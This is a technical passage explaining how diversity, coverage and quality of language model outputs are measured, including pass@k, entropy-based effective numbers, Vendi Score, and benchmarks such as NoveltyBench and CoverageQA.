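Programming benchmarks also draw many responses per question. Their usual score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, though it can look like a measure of coverage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, on 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with a single response per problem and 70.2% with 100.

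Drawing exactly $k$ responses and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ (200 in their experiments) and count the correct ones, $c$. Then they work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would contain no correct response:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ wrong responses divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$. With $n=10$, $c=3$ and $k=5$, it is 21/252, so pass@5 is 0.917. The benchmark score is the average pass@$k$ over all problems.

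A simpler formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, uses the observed accuracy in place of the true one. It would give 0.832 here, but it is biased. If a model is right half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. In two draws, it gets none right 25% of the time, one right 50%, and both right 25%. The simpler formula returns 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The formula with binomial coefficients returns 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

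Under pass@k, a set of $k$ answers gets full marks if at least one is correct. On the planet question, every response from Models A and B is correct, so $c=n$ and pass@k is 1 for both at any $k$.

Variety can still raise pass@k indirectly, because varied attempts at a hard problem are less likely to fail in the same way. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt but at 0.8 with 100. The benefit disappears once most attempts succeed. Karouzos and colleagues report that all 13 Olmo 3 versions they tested solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, within 16 attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt was 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning version, so pass@16 did not show a large difference in reliability or any difference in variety there may have been.

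Earlier research on question answering met the same limitation with recall@K, the share of questions for which any of the top $K$ documents contains a correct answer. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) adds a coverage score for questions with several correct answers and finds that generated documents tend to cover fewer of them than retrieved documents do. One of its datasets, TriviaQA, lists 14 answers per question, but these include alternative names for the same thing, so full coverage requires a model to use several names for one answer.

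### Effective numbers

The difference between Models A and B lies in their proportions, which are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for B. *Shannon entropy* combines such shares $p_i$ into a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the two models, the sums are

$$H_A = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802$$

$$H_B = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.089$$

An entropy score is hard to interpret by itself. The *effective number* is the number of equally common answers that would give the same score. Since $m$ equally common answers have an entropy of $\ln m$, an entropy of $H$ corresponds to $e^H$ effective answers. Model A has $e^{0.802}$, or 2.23 effective answers, and Model B has $e^{1.089}$, or 2.97.

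The *Simpson index* is the probability that two random responses give the same answer. If both draws follow the shares above, this is the sum of the squared shares, which is $0.49+0.04+0.01=0.54$ for A and $0.16+0.09+0.09=0.34$ for B. With $m$ equally common answers it would be $1/m$, so its inverse is again an effective number, $1/0.54=1.85$ for A and $1/0.34=2.94$ for B.

Ecologists used these diversity measures long before language models existed, applying them to species rather than answers. In 1973, M. O. Hill unified them into one family whose members differ only in how much weight they give rare species.

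| Effective number | Model A | Model B | Effect of rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of distinct answers | 3 | 3 | As much as common ones |
| From Shannon entropy | 2.23 | 2.97 | In proportion to their share |
| From the Simpson index | 1.85 | 2.94 | Small, because squaring shrinks small shares |
| One divided by the largest share | 1.43 | 2.50 | None |

The rows are useful for different purposes. The count is informative for someone who will draw a thousand names for a thousand horses, because the rare names matter to them. For someone who wants to know how likely two users are to get the same name, the Simpson row is the relevant one.

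d'Aliberti and colleagues use the complement of the Simpson index, the probability that two correct responses give different solutions. It would be 0.46 for A and 0.66 for B. They restrict it to correct responses because a count of distinct correct answers rises with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct responses evenly over four solutions. Another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10% of the time. Ten draws would contain 1.61 distinct correct solutions from the first and 1.65 from the second, on average. Two correct responses differ with probability 0.75 for the first model and only 0.18 for the second.

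Strong models can be accurate without giving varied answers. On 128 hard graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but the eight responses to each problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Over the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench, the leading models got 99.1% of questions right and averaged 0.232 on the score for differing pairs. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts. This comparison may favour the small model, because d'Aliberti and colleagues compute the score only where a model gave enough correct responses, so the two averages may cover different problems.

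Small samples also tend to lower effective numbers. A model that names each of the eight planets with equal probability has an effective number of 8, but ten draws from it always contain uneven counts. The expected sum of squared shares in the sample is 0.2125 instead of 0.125, which corresponds to 4.7 effective answers.

Much of this bias comes from pairing responses with themselves. An evaluator can count matches only among the 45 pairs of separate responses. In Model A's set, 22 pairs match (21 pairs of Mars and one of Saturn), and in Model B's set, 12 do. For a uniform model, the expected share of matching pairs is 1/8 whether there are ten draws or a thousand. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the sample from 8 to 32 draws per problem, their score changed by at most 0.010 for the small models they tried. By contrast, a count of distinct answers can rise but not fall as draws are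 added.

### Answers that differ by degree

All the scores so far treat two answers as either the same or entirely different. For stories or advice, an evaluator may prefer to say how different two responses are, using a distance $d_{ij}$ between 0 (the same) and 1 (nothing in common). The average distance between two randomly chosen responses is *Rao's quadratic entropy*, named after the statistician C. R. Rao:

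$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

If every pair of different planets has distance 1, $Q$ is the probability that two draws differ, so it is 0.46 for A and 0.66 for B as before. Now suppose the evaluator considers Mars and Earth half alike because both are rocky, and Saturn unlike either. The similarities, which are 1 minus the distances, form a matrix:

| | Mars | Earth | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|
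| Mars | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Earth | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Saturn | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Model A, $Q = 2(0.7 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 1) = 0.39$. The same calculation for Model B gives 0.54. Both scores drop because two of the planets are similar, so variety between them counts for less.

Researchers usually average the distance over pairs of different responses and call the result *mean pairwise distance*, often using cosine distance between embeddings. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) uses this version for information-seeking questions. For ten responses, mean pairwise distance is 10/9 of $Q$, so the choice between them matters only when comparing sample sets of different sizes.

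The *Vendi Score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, turns similarities into an effective number. It uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, which describe how much variation lies along each of several independent directions. The evaluator fills an $n \times n$ matrix with the similarities between all $n$ responses, divides it by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. For cosine similarities they are never negative and they sum to 1, so one can treat them like the shares of distinct answers:

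$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose a sample set contains one response for each planet in the matrix above. Saturn has zero similarity to the other two, so it contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Mars and Earth have a similarity of 0.5, so they contribute an eigenvalue of $1+0.5=1.5$ for what they share and $1-0.5=0.5$ for how they differ. Dividing the eigenvalues by 3, the number of responses, gives 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167. Their entropy is $0.366+0.347+0.299=1.011$, so the Vendi Score is $e^{1.011}=2.75$. The score would be 3 if the three responses had zero similarity to each other, and 1 if they were identical.

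The same calculation applies to the full sets of ten responses. If different planets have zero similarity, the eigenvalues are the planets' shares, and the Vendi Scores equal the Shannon effective numbers, 2.23 for A and 2.97 for B. If Mars and Earth have a similarity of 0.5, the scores fall to 2.10 for A and 2.71 for B.

In Su and colleagues' examples with real vectors, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German, represented by their grammatical features, have a Vendi Score of 1.3. Replacing the last three with Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba raises the score to 2.4. Another test used samples of 1,000 lines of text, first from news alone, then with scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube added one at a time. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 138, 179 and 203. Mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.917, 0.941 and 0.952, so the later additions barely changed it. That measure has little room to rise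 near the top of its scale, because ten equally common, unrelated kinds of text already give 0.90 and twenty give 0.95.

### Different sets with the same mean similarity

An average over pairs can also hide how the responses in a set are distributed. Suppose one set of twenty metaphors for time has 18 identical river metaphors, one comparison to a thief and one to a mirror. If identical responses have a similarity of 1 and different metaphors have a similarity of 0, then 153 of the 190 pairs match and the mean similarity is 153/190, or 0.805. A second set of twenty mild rephrasings of the river metaphor, each with a similarity of 0.805 to every other, has the same mean.

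Mean pairwise distance can treat two models' sets of answers as equally diverse even when, under functional equivalence, the first set has three distinct answers and the second has one. After the first answer, a user who kept asking would eventually get two new ideas from the first model and none from the second.

The Vendi Score does separate them, but in the opposite direction. It is 1.48 for the first set and 2.78 for the second, because nineteen small differences in wording raise the score more than two rare ideas do. An embedding model less sensitive to wording would place the rephrasings closer together and lower the second set's score. An evaluator who reports only one of these numbers is implicitly choosing whether to value many slight variations over a few rare alternatives.

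Hu and colleagues also point out that distances between whole responses can understate the variety in a set whose members each cover many viewpoints. They use a language model to split responses into separate claims and report the share that are distinct. They call this share "coverage diversity", although it involves no list of acceptable answers. Because it is a ratio, sets with different numbers of distinct answers can get the same score. Five responses that each name the same four capitals contain 20 claims, four of them distinct, and score 0.2, as do five responses that all say "Nairobi".

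### One model, several models and pooled answers

A sample set from one model shows the variety that its users encounter. If people use different models, the variety they encounter as a group depends on the pooled responses, which can be varied even if each model is repetitive. For example, if one model always answers Mars and another always answers Jupiter, each has an effective number of 1, but a pool with equal numbers of responses from each has an effective number of 2.

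The probability that two draws differ splits neatly into these parts. With equal numbers of responses from each model,

$$\text{pooled diversity} = \text{average diversity within models} + \text{diversity between models}$$

For the Mars and Jupiter models, the pooled value is 0.5, all of which comes from differences between the models. For Models A and B, the pool contains 11 responses for Mars, 5 for Saturn and 4 for Earth, so the pooled value is 0.595. The average within the models is 0.56, so differences between them account for only 0.035. Both models give the same three planets, so coverage stays at 3/8 even though pooling doubles the number of responses from ten to twenty.

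A fair test of pooling keeps the total number of answers fixed, because extra answers can raise coverage by themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues did this in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), with 18 open models and a budget of 50 answers per question. Each model had to list as many answers as it could in one response, so the answers were not independent draws.

| Source of the 50 answers | Questions with fixed lists | Hand-written open questions | Questions from ChatGPT users |
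|---|---|---|---|
| Best model overall | 96.9% | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| Two best models, half each | 97.1% | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Best model for each question | 97.9% | 59.6% | 33.0% |

The scores essentially measure coverage for questions with fixed lists of answers, and for open questions they also weight each distinct answer by its quality. Pooling the two best models raised scores slightly on two sets of questions and lowered them on the third, presumably because the second model's answers overlapped with the first's or were worse. Choosing the best model for each question did much better, but Liu and colleagues made that choice after seeing the scores. Picking the highest of 18 scores partly selects for lucky samples, so some of the gain would probably disappear if the models were sampled again.

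In ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pooling responses from two models covered more solutions than either model did alone, because different models had settled on different solutions. Whether pooling helps depends on the pair of models, and it may not help even if each model has a high diversity score.

Hu and colleagues distinguish *per-input* diversity, which compares responses to the same prompt, from *across-input* diversity, which compares responses to different prompts. If a model writes ten quite different openings for one story and reuses them for all its other stories, its per-input diversity is high but its across-input diversity is low.

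### CoverageQA

Coverage is easiest to measure on questions whose acceptable answers someone has already listed. Wong and colleagues built CoverageQA for this purpose. Its main part has 105 questions with an average of 28.7 valid answers each, and a smaller part contains hand-picked questions.

The lists come from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. A program starts with a category, such as countries, and adds conditions until the number of matching entries falls within a chosen range, for example 20 to 40. GPT-4 then turns the conditions into a question, such as "Name a country located in Europe that uses the Euro as its currency." The researchers removed redundant or unsuitable questions. Such lists need updating as facts change. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so a grader using a list from 2024 would mark it wrong.

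Wong and colleagues draw 100 responses per question and report the share of listed answers that occur. They call this share recall, and it is the same as coverage as defined here. For models whose token probabilities are available, they compute the answer distribution directly and measure its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the list. If all responses are valid, this divergence is $\ln S - H$, where $S$ is the number of listed answers and $H$ is the Shannon entropy. For the planets, it is 1.28 for A and 0.99 for B, and a model that gave each planet equal probability would score 0.

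The larger models did somewhat worse on this score. The average divergence was 2.75 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 3.28 with 70 billion. For Llama 3.1, it was 2.60 for the smaller model and 2.78 for the larger. A perfect score requires every answer to be equally likely, although questions of this kind don't determine how likely each answer should be.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, used an adapted version with 40 questions and drew 128 responses to each. They noticed that the answer lists leave out some alternative names, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each response to a listed answer or reject it. This step treats "Yellowstone" and "Yellowstone National Park" as one answer. From the matched responses they computed three scores:

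- *Precision* is the share of responses that match any listed answer.
- *Entropy* is the Shannon entropy of the correct responses, with wrong ones left out.
- *Coverage-n* is the share of listed answers that occur at least once in $n$ responses.

Model A would have a precision of 1, an entropy of 0.80 and a coverage-10 of 0.375. If it had output "Pluto" instead of "Earth", its precision would be 0.9 and its coverage-10 would be 0.25. Replacing one "Mars" with "Pluto" would also lower precision to 0.9 but leave coverage unchanged.

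The table gives their results for three models after post-training. The effective numbers are $e^H$, on the assumption that the researchers used natural logarithms.

| Model | Temperature | Precision | Entropy | Effective number | Coverage-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.986 | 1.442 | 4.2 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 0.982 | 1.948 | 7.0 | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 1.9 | 0.086 |
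| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5 | 0.985 | 0.944 | 2.6 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 0.994 | 0.771 | 2.2 | 0.096 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 | 0.990 | 1.259 | 3.5 | 0.167 |

Qwen had the lowest coverage but was almost never wrong, so ranking by precision alone would have put it first. At temperature 1, its 128 responses covered less than a tenth of the listed answers on average. A model that sampled uniformly from a list of 29 answers would cover about 99% of them in 128 draws, so the low scores are not due to too few samples.

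The sampling method may account for part of it. Zhang, Wang and Soh used min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.1, which discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. If a model gave California a probability of 87%, min-p would discard any other first token below 8.7%, and all the other states together have only 13%. The model could output many states under ordinary sampling at temperature 1 but almost none except California under min-p.

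## Scoring quality and diversity together

A model that outputs random words rarely repeats itself, so it can score highly on diversity. To separate useful variety from noise, an evaluator also has to judge how good each answer is and decide how to combine quality with diversity.

Suppose three models each suggest ten names for a horse, and each name gets a quality score from 1 to 10. Model P gives the same excellent name ten times. Model Q gives ten different names, all rather poor. Model R gives four different good names and repeats some of them.

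| Model | Distinct names | Quality of each | Distinct names scoring 5 or more | Summed quality of distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Q | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

Counting the names that pass a threshold of 5 puts R first, while adding up quality puts Q first. Lowering the threshold to 4 would also put Q first. An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting the number of distinct names and their quality separately, but this gives no overall ranking, because Q has the most names and P has the best single name.

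### Counting only answers that pass a threshold

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure what they call *effective semantic diversity*, the number of distinct answers that pass a quality check divided by the number of responses. Most of their analysis uses computer programs, because a machine can check both their quality and whether two of them are equivalent. They took 108 competition problems and removed the task, leaving only a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function. The model could then write any function that accepts such input.

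A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, so even a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all the tests. The method therefore merges programs that differ only in cases the tests miss, so it can undercount distinct programs but not overcount them.

A model can produce more duplicates and still score higher on this measure. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which eight work and seven of those are distinct. It scores 7/32, or 0.22. Another model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 work but only 14 of those are distinct. It scores 14/32, or 0.44, because it wrote twice as many distinct working programs, even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

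Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared models after SFT with models after RL. Effective semantic diversity was 2.49 standard deviations higher after RL, but diversity among working programs alone was 3.12 standard deviations lower. RL had raised the share of working programs enough to outweigh the extra duplicates.

For stories, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

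$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

Post-trained models scored 3.60 standard deviations below base models on diversity without the quality terms, but 1.50 above them when those terms were included. The formula may explain part of this reversal, because quality enters it twice. Doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score, while doubling the distance between stories doubles it.

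As printed, the pairwise formula for programs gives full marks for difference to any pair with one working program and one broken one. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, even though it produced only one distinct working program. This is a reason for some caution about the size of the gains on code. The formula for stories avoids this problem because a worthless story reduces the score of any pair containing it to zero.

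Stories and advice have no natural pass mark, and a score that is good for one request may be poor for another. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give more varied answers, therefore sets a separate threshold for each prompt. A reward model scores five responses from the model as it was before this training. The threshold is the lowest of these scores plus a fixed fraction of the gap between the mean and the highest. If the scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction were one half, the threshold would be $2 + 0.5 \times (8-5) = 3.5$.

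Only responses that reach the threshold earn credit for diversity. The training also deducts points for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting, which could raise a diversity score without giving the user a new idea. Because the threshold is relative to the original model, bad answers can pass on prompts that the original model handled badly.

### A user who may ask again

NoveltyBench adds up the quality of distinct answers, but it gives each answer a weight equal to the chance that a user gets to see it. Like the reader in Moffat and Zobel's search measure, the user sees the first answer and then asks for another with probability $p$ each time, so the chance of seeing answer $i$ is $p^{i-1}$. If that answer has quality $u_i$, the user gains $u_i$ when it is new and nothing when it repeats an earlier one. With $n_i = 1$ for a new answer and $n_i = 0$ for a repeat, the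 expected gain over $k$ answers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

If every answer were new, the weights would add up to $1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1} = (1-p^k)/(1-p)$. Dividing by this amount puts the score on the same ten-point scale as quality:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Zhang and colleagues use $p = 0.8$ and ten answers, so the denominator is 4.46 and its reciprocal is 0.224. If a set contains three distinct answers, each worth 10, and they first appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, the score is $0.224 \times 10 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 5.47$. If they first appear at positions 1, 4 and 8, the score is $0.224 \times 10 \times (1 + 0.512 + 0.210) = 3.86$. One perfect answer repeated ten times scores 2.24.

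Independent draws come in random order, so the utility score on a single prompt depends partly on luck. Averaging the score over all possible orders removes this luck and shows that the score also depends on how often the model gives each answer. If a model answers Mars seven times, Saturn twice and Earth once, and each planet is worth 10, its average is 4.46. A model that gives the same three planets four, three and three times averages 5.02, because its rarer answers tend to appear sooner.

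The value of $p$ matters more. The table shows how four sample sets of ten answers score as the user becomes more patient.

| Sample set | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer worth 10, repeated | 10 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Three answers worth 10, new at positions 1, 4 and 8 | 10 | 5.67 | 3.86 | 3 |
| Three answers worth 10, new at positions 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 8.76 | 5.47 | 3 |
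| Ten different answers worth 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A set of ten mediocre answers ranks last for a user who looks at one answer but first for a user who looks at all of them. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change with the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, where larger models did better at $p = 0$ but lost utility faster as $p$ rose. A ranking at $p = 0.8$ therefore applies to one assumed user. Zhang and colleagues call for studies of how people actually ask for alternatives.

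This user is also unrealistic because the chance of asking again never changes. A real person who loved the first name would probably stop, and one who got Silver Mist three times in a row might give up. Asking again in the same conversation would also put the earlier answers in the model's context, whereas NoveltyBench generates each answer separately. The score therefore fits someone who keeps pressing a regenerate button better than someone who asks for another answer in the chat.

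### NoveltyBench and the models of early 2025

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, in four categories: random choices, factual questions with many correct answers, creative writing, and subjective questions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers removed inappropriate requests and limited the influence of a few heavy users, whose conversations had made topics such as anime too common. GPT-4o then picked the prompts that should have several good answers.

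GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 85% of the 100 prompts they labelled by hand. Some of the prompts it accepted call for little variety. One asks for an introduction to "audit" as a research method in social science, and a user with one good introduction may not need a second. Liu and colleagues dropped eight of the 100 hand-written prompts before using them, four because they asked for several answers at once and four because they didn't have several correct answers.

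Zhang and colleagues drew ten independent responses to every prompt at temperature 1, without web search or other tools. The classifier described earlier grouped equivalent responses, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored their quality. Raw reward scores can be any number, so the researchers converted them to whole numbers from 1 to 10. They scored 2,400 responses to an older set of test questions with the reward model and chose cut-offs that gave the same distribution of scores as GPT-4's ratings. High scores are therefore about as common as they would be from GPT-4, but the two models may not give them to the same responses.

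The 20 models they tested are now of historical interest. The table gives nine of them.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

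Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was the lowest of the 20, barely above the 2.24 a model would get for repeating one perfect answer. Its individual answers may well have been better than most, but those after the first added little to its score.

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of any model but came only fifteenth in utility because its answers were poor. Its new answers averaged an estimated 3.2 to 3.9 out of 10 (with early answers counting more), compared with 5.8 to 7.4 for Gemma 2 2B. These are rough estimates from the two columns, assuming that new answers become rarer as the draws go on. Gemma came first in utility because it gave almost as many distinct answers as Llama and the reward model rated them much higher.

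Smaller models generally gave more distinct answers than larger ones from the same family. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in stories by post-trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, but the opposite trend for the base versions of those models, so size alone doesn't explain the trend. Utility follows size less closely. In the Llama family, it was highest at eight billion parameters.

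### Diversity coverage and models of 2026

Liu and colleagues drop the impatient user. Their *diversity coverage*, the score behind the pooling results above, adds up the quality of the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest possible total for that number of answers. For a budget of $B$ answers scored out of 10, this is

$$\text{diversity coverage} = \frac{\text{summed quality of distinct answers}}{10\,B}$$

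A set of ten answers scores 30% if it contains three distinct answers worth 10 each, wherever they appear, and 10% if it repeats one perfect answer ten times. These are the values in the last column of the patience table divided by 10, so diversity coverage is the utility score for a user who never stops asking. Order still matters slightly, because only the first answer in each group of equivalent ones contributes its quality.

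Ignoring order makes sense when someone will use the whole set. A researcher generating training data needs all 50 examples, and a team collecting ideas for a campaign will probably read the full list. The utility score better suits a person who goes through answers one by one and may stop early. For that person, diversity coverage can hide a problem that Liu and colleagues found, which is that when a model lists many answers in one response, their quality falls towards the end of the list.

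They tested 18 open models and five commercial ones on 200 of the WildChat prompts, asking each model to list as many answers as it could until they had 50. The table gives eight of the results.

| Model | Distinct answers in 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.9 | 3.9 | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.5 | 4.4 | 21.5% |
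| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1 | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 2.4 | 9.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 scores, because a model that lists its answers has the earlier ones in its context. GPT-4o mini gave 2.65 distinct answers in ten under NoveltyBench's independent draws and 28.1 in 50 here. Within this table, the four newer commercial models gave slightly fewer distinct answers than GPT-4o mini, which is from 2024. They scored higher because their answers were better, so the results are no evidence that these models had become more varied.

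The smallest OLMo model ranked first even though its answers averaged 3 out of 10 for quality, for the same reason that Model Q won on summed quality. Fifty different answers that each score 3 give a diversity coverage of 30%, while twelve different answers that each score 10 give 24%. Many people would prefer the twelve. Even nonsense adds to the total, because the lowest quality score is 1. Fifty nonsense answers would give 10% if the classifier counted them all as different, slightly more than Llama 3.2 1B scored.

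### Three meanings of novelty

NoveltyBench counts an answer as novel if the same model has not already given it in the same sample set. Other researchers compare an answer with those of other models, or with what people have produced. An answer can be novel by one of these comparisons but not by another. For example, a model might reply "Oolong" whenever someone asks for a horse's name. The name is new among the model's own answers only the first time. If other models all suggest "Silver Mist", "Oolong" is unusual among models. But it isn't new compared with what people have produced, since one of the human writers for NoveltyBench suggested it.

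Diversity coverage, like NoveltyBench, compares a model with itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) also compares models with each other. It measures how similar responses are within and between models, using 100 of the about 26,000 open-ended requests in its Infinity-Chat dataset, which come from WildChat. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) disputes how much those similarity scores show.

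In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) use human answers as the reference. They collected more than 200,000 responses and ratings from over 30 tests of human creativity, then trained models to favour answers that score well on some mix of novelty, diversity, surprise and quality. Their diversity score is the average embedding distance between an answer and the other answers to the same prompt. Their surprise score measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so nonsense would score very high on it.

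Their novelty score measures novelty only indirectly. It is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning the words within a text are and the same figure for the reference answers. A text whose words are unusually close in meaning therefore counts as novel too. An exact copy of an eccentric human answer could also score well, because the score doesn't account for whether the idea is already in the collection. Even a direct check against the collection couldn't show that nobody has ever had the idea.

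In papers that cite a result on NoveltyBench, "novelty" therefore usually means something narrower than a reader might assume. For example, *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that its method raised GPT-4o mini's number of distinct answers by 28%. The model repeated itself less, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the extra answers were good, or whether other models or people would have given them too.

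### One reward model for many tastes

NoveltyBench and diversity coverage both measure quality with the same Skywork reward model, so any bias in it affects both. The reward model is based on Gemma 2 27B, and the three Gemma 2 models took the top three places for utility in the 2025 results. That may be a coincidence, and scoring the same responses with a reward model from another family would help to check. Ismayilzada and colleagues also used this reward model to train some of their models, then tested their method on NoveltyBench. Any gain in utility for those models could come partly from learning to produce responses that this reward model scores highly.

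A single score also hides disagreement between people. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected an unusually large number of opinions per answer. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people chose the response they preferred in each of ten pairs. Together, these tasks produced 31,250 judgements. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for a response was the probability it gave to that response.

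All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well where people disagreed most and where they rated responses about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current reward models can't detect when several answers are equally acceptable. If a reward model scores one of those answers higher for no reason people share, a language model trained on its scores would learn to favour that answer.

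The result is less conclusive than it looks, because some of the drop would occur even with an excellent reward model. When all the responses in a group have nearly the same average rating, much of their order is due to chance, which no score can predict. Average ratings are also less certain where people disagree. A fairer benchmark would be a second panel of 25 people rating the same responses. If its averages also tracked the first panel's poorly, the drop would be mostly due to the data.

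Serving different tastes is one of the main reasons to want variety, but a score built on average quality cannot detect whether a set of answers does this, even when a reward model predicts the averages perfectly. Suppose half of all riders rate "Luna Mist" 10 and "Greg" 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both names average 6, so the pair scores the same as two bland names that everybody rates 6. Yet every rider who sees Luna Mist and Greg finds a name they rate 10.

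*The Human Creativity Benchmark* collected 15,000 judgements from professionals in five creative fields. The professionals tended to agree on matters such as technical correctness and visual hierarchy, and to differ on aesthetic direction and how much conceptual risk to take. A single quality score is therefore easier to defend as a check for faults than as a measure of appeal. This is a reason to use the score as a threshold, as long as the threshold is low enough to let unusual answers through.

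Errors in grouping the answers add to those in scoring them. Liu and colleagues rechecked NoveltyBench's classifier on 100 pairs from Infinity-Chat and found it right 88% of the time, compared with 79% in the original test. But its F1 score was lower, at 0.735 instead of 0.811, so it was less reliable on the pairs that count towards F1 than its accuracy suggests. When the classifier wrongly treats a repeat as new, the model gets full credit for it. A perfect answer repeated ten times would score about 3.3 instead of 2.24 if the classifier got one pair in five wrong, as assumed earlier, though that rate is too high for nearly identical answers. Fourteen of the 20 models from early 2025 scored less than 3.3.

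## Matching the range and proportions of human answers

None of the scores described so far accounts for how many people would give each answer. Suppose a survey asks whether schools should set less homework, the same amount or more, and 50% of people say less, 30% the same and 20% more. A model could give all three answers, each with good reasons, but in quite different proportions. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is supposed to do when people disagree.

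Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims, and each calls for a different measurement.

- *Overton pluralism* means that a response presents every reasonable answer. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) The evaluator needs a list of the reasonable answers and a way to detect which of them a response contains.
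- *Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully adopts a given perspective, such as that of teachers or of an ethical theory. The evaluator needs independent evidence of what someone with that perspective would say.
- *Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The evaluator needs the population's shares and the model's shares.

A response that explains all three positions on homework would satisfy the first aim, even if the model repeated it word for word to every user. Judging the third aim requires more than one response.

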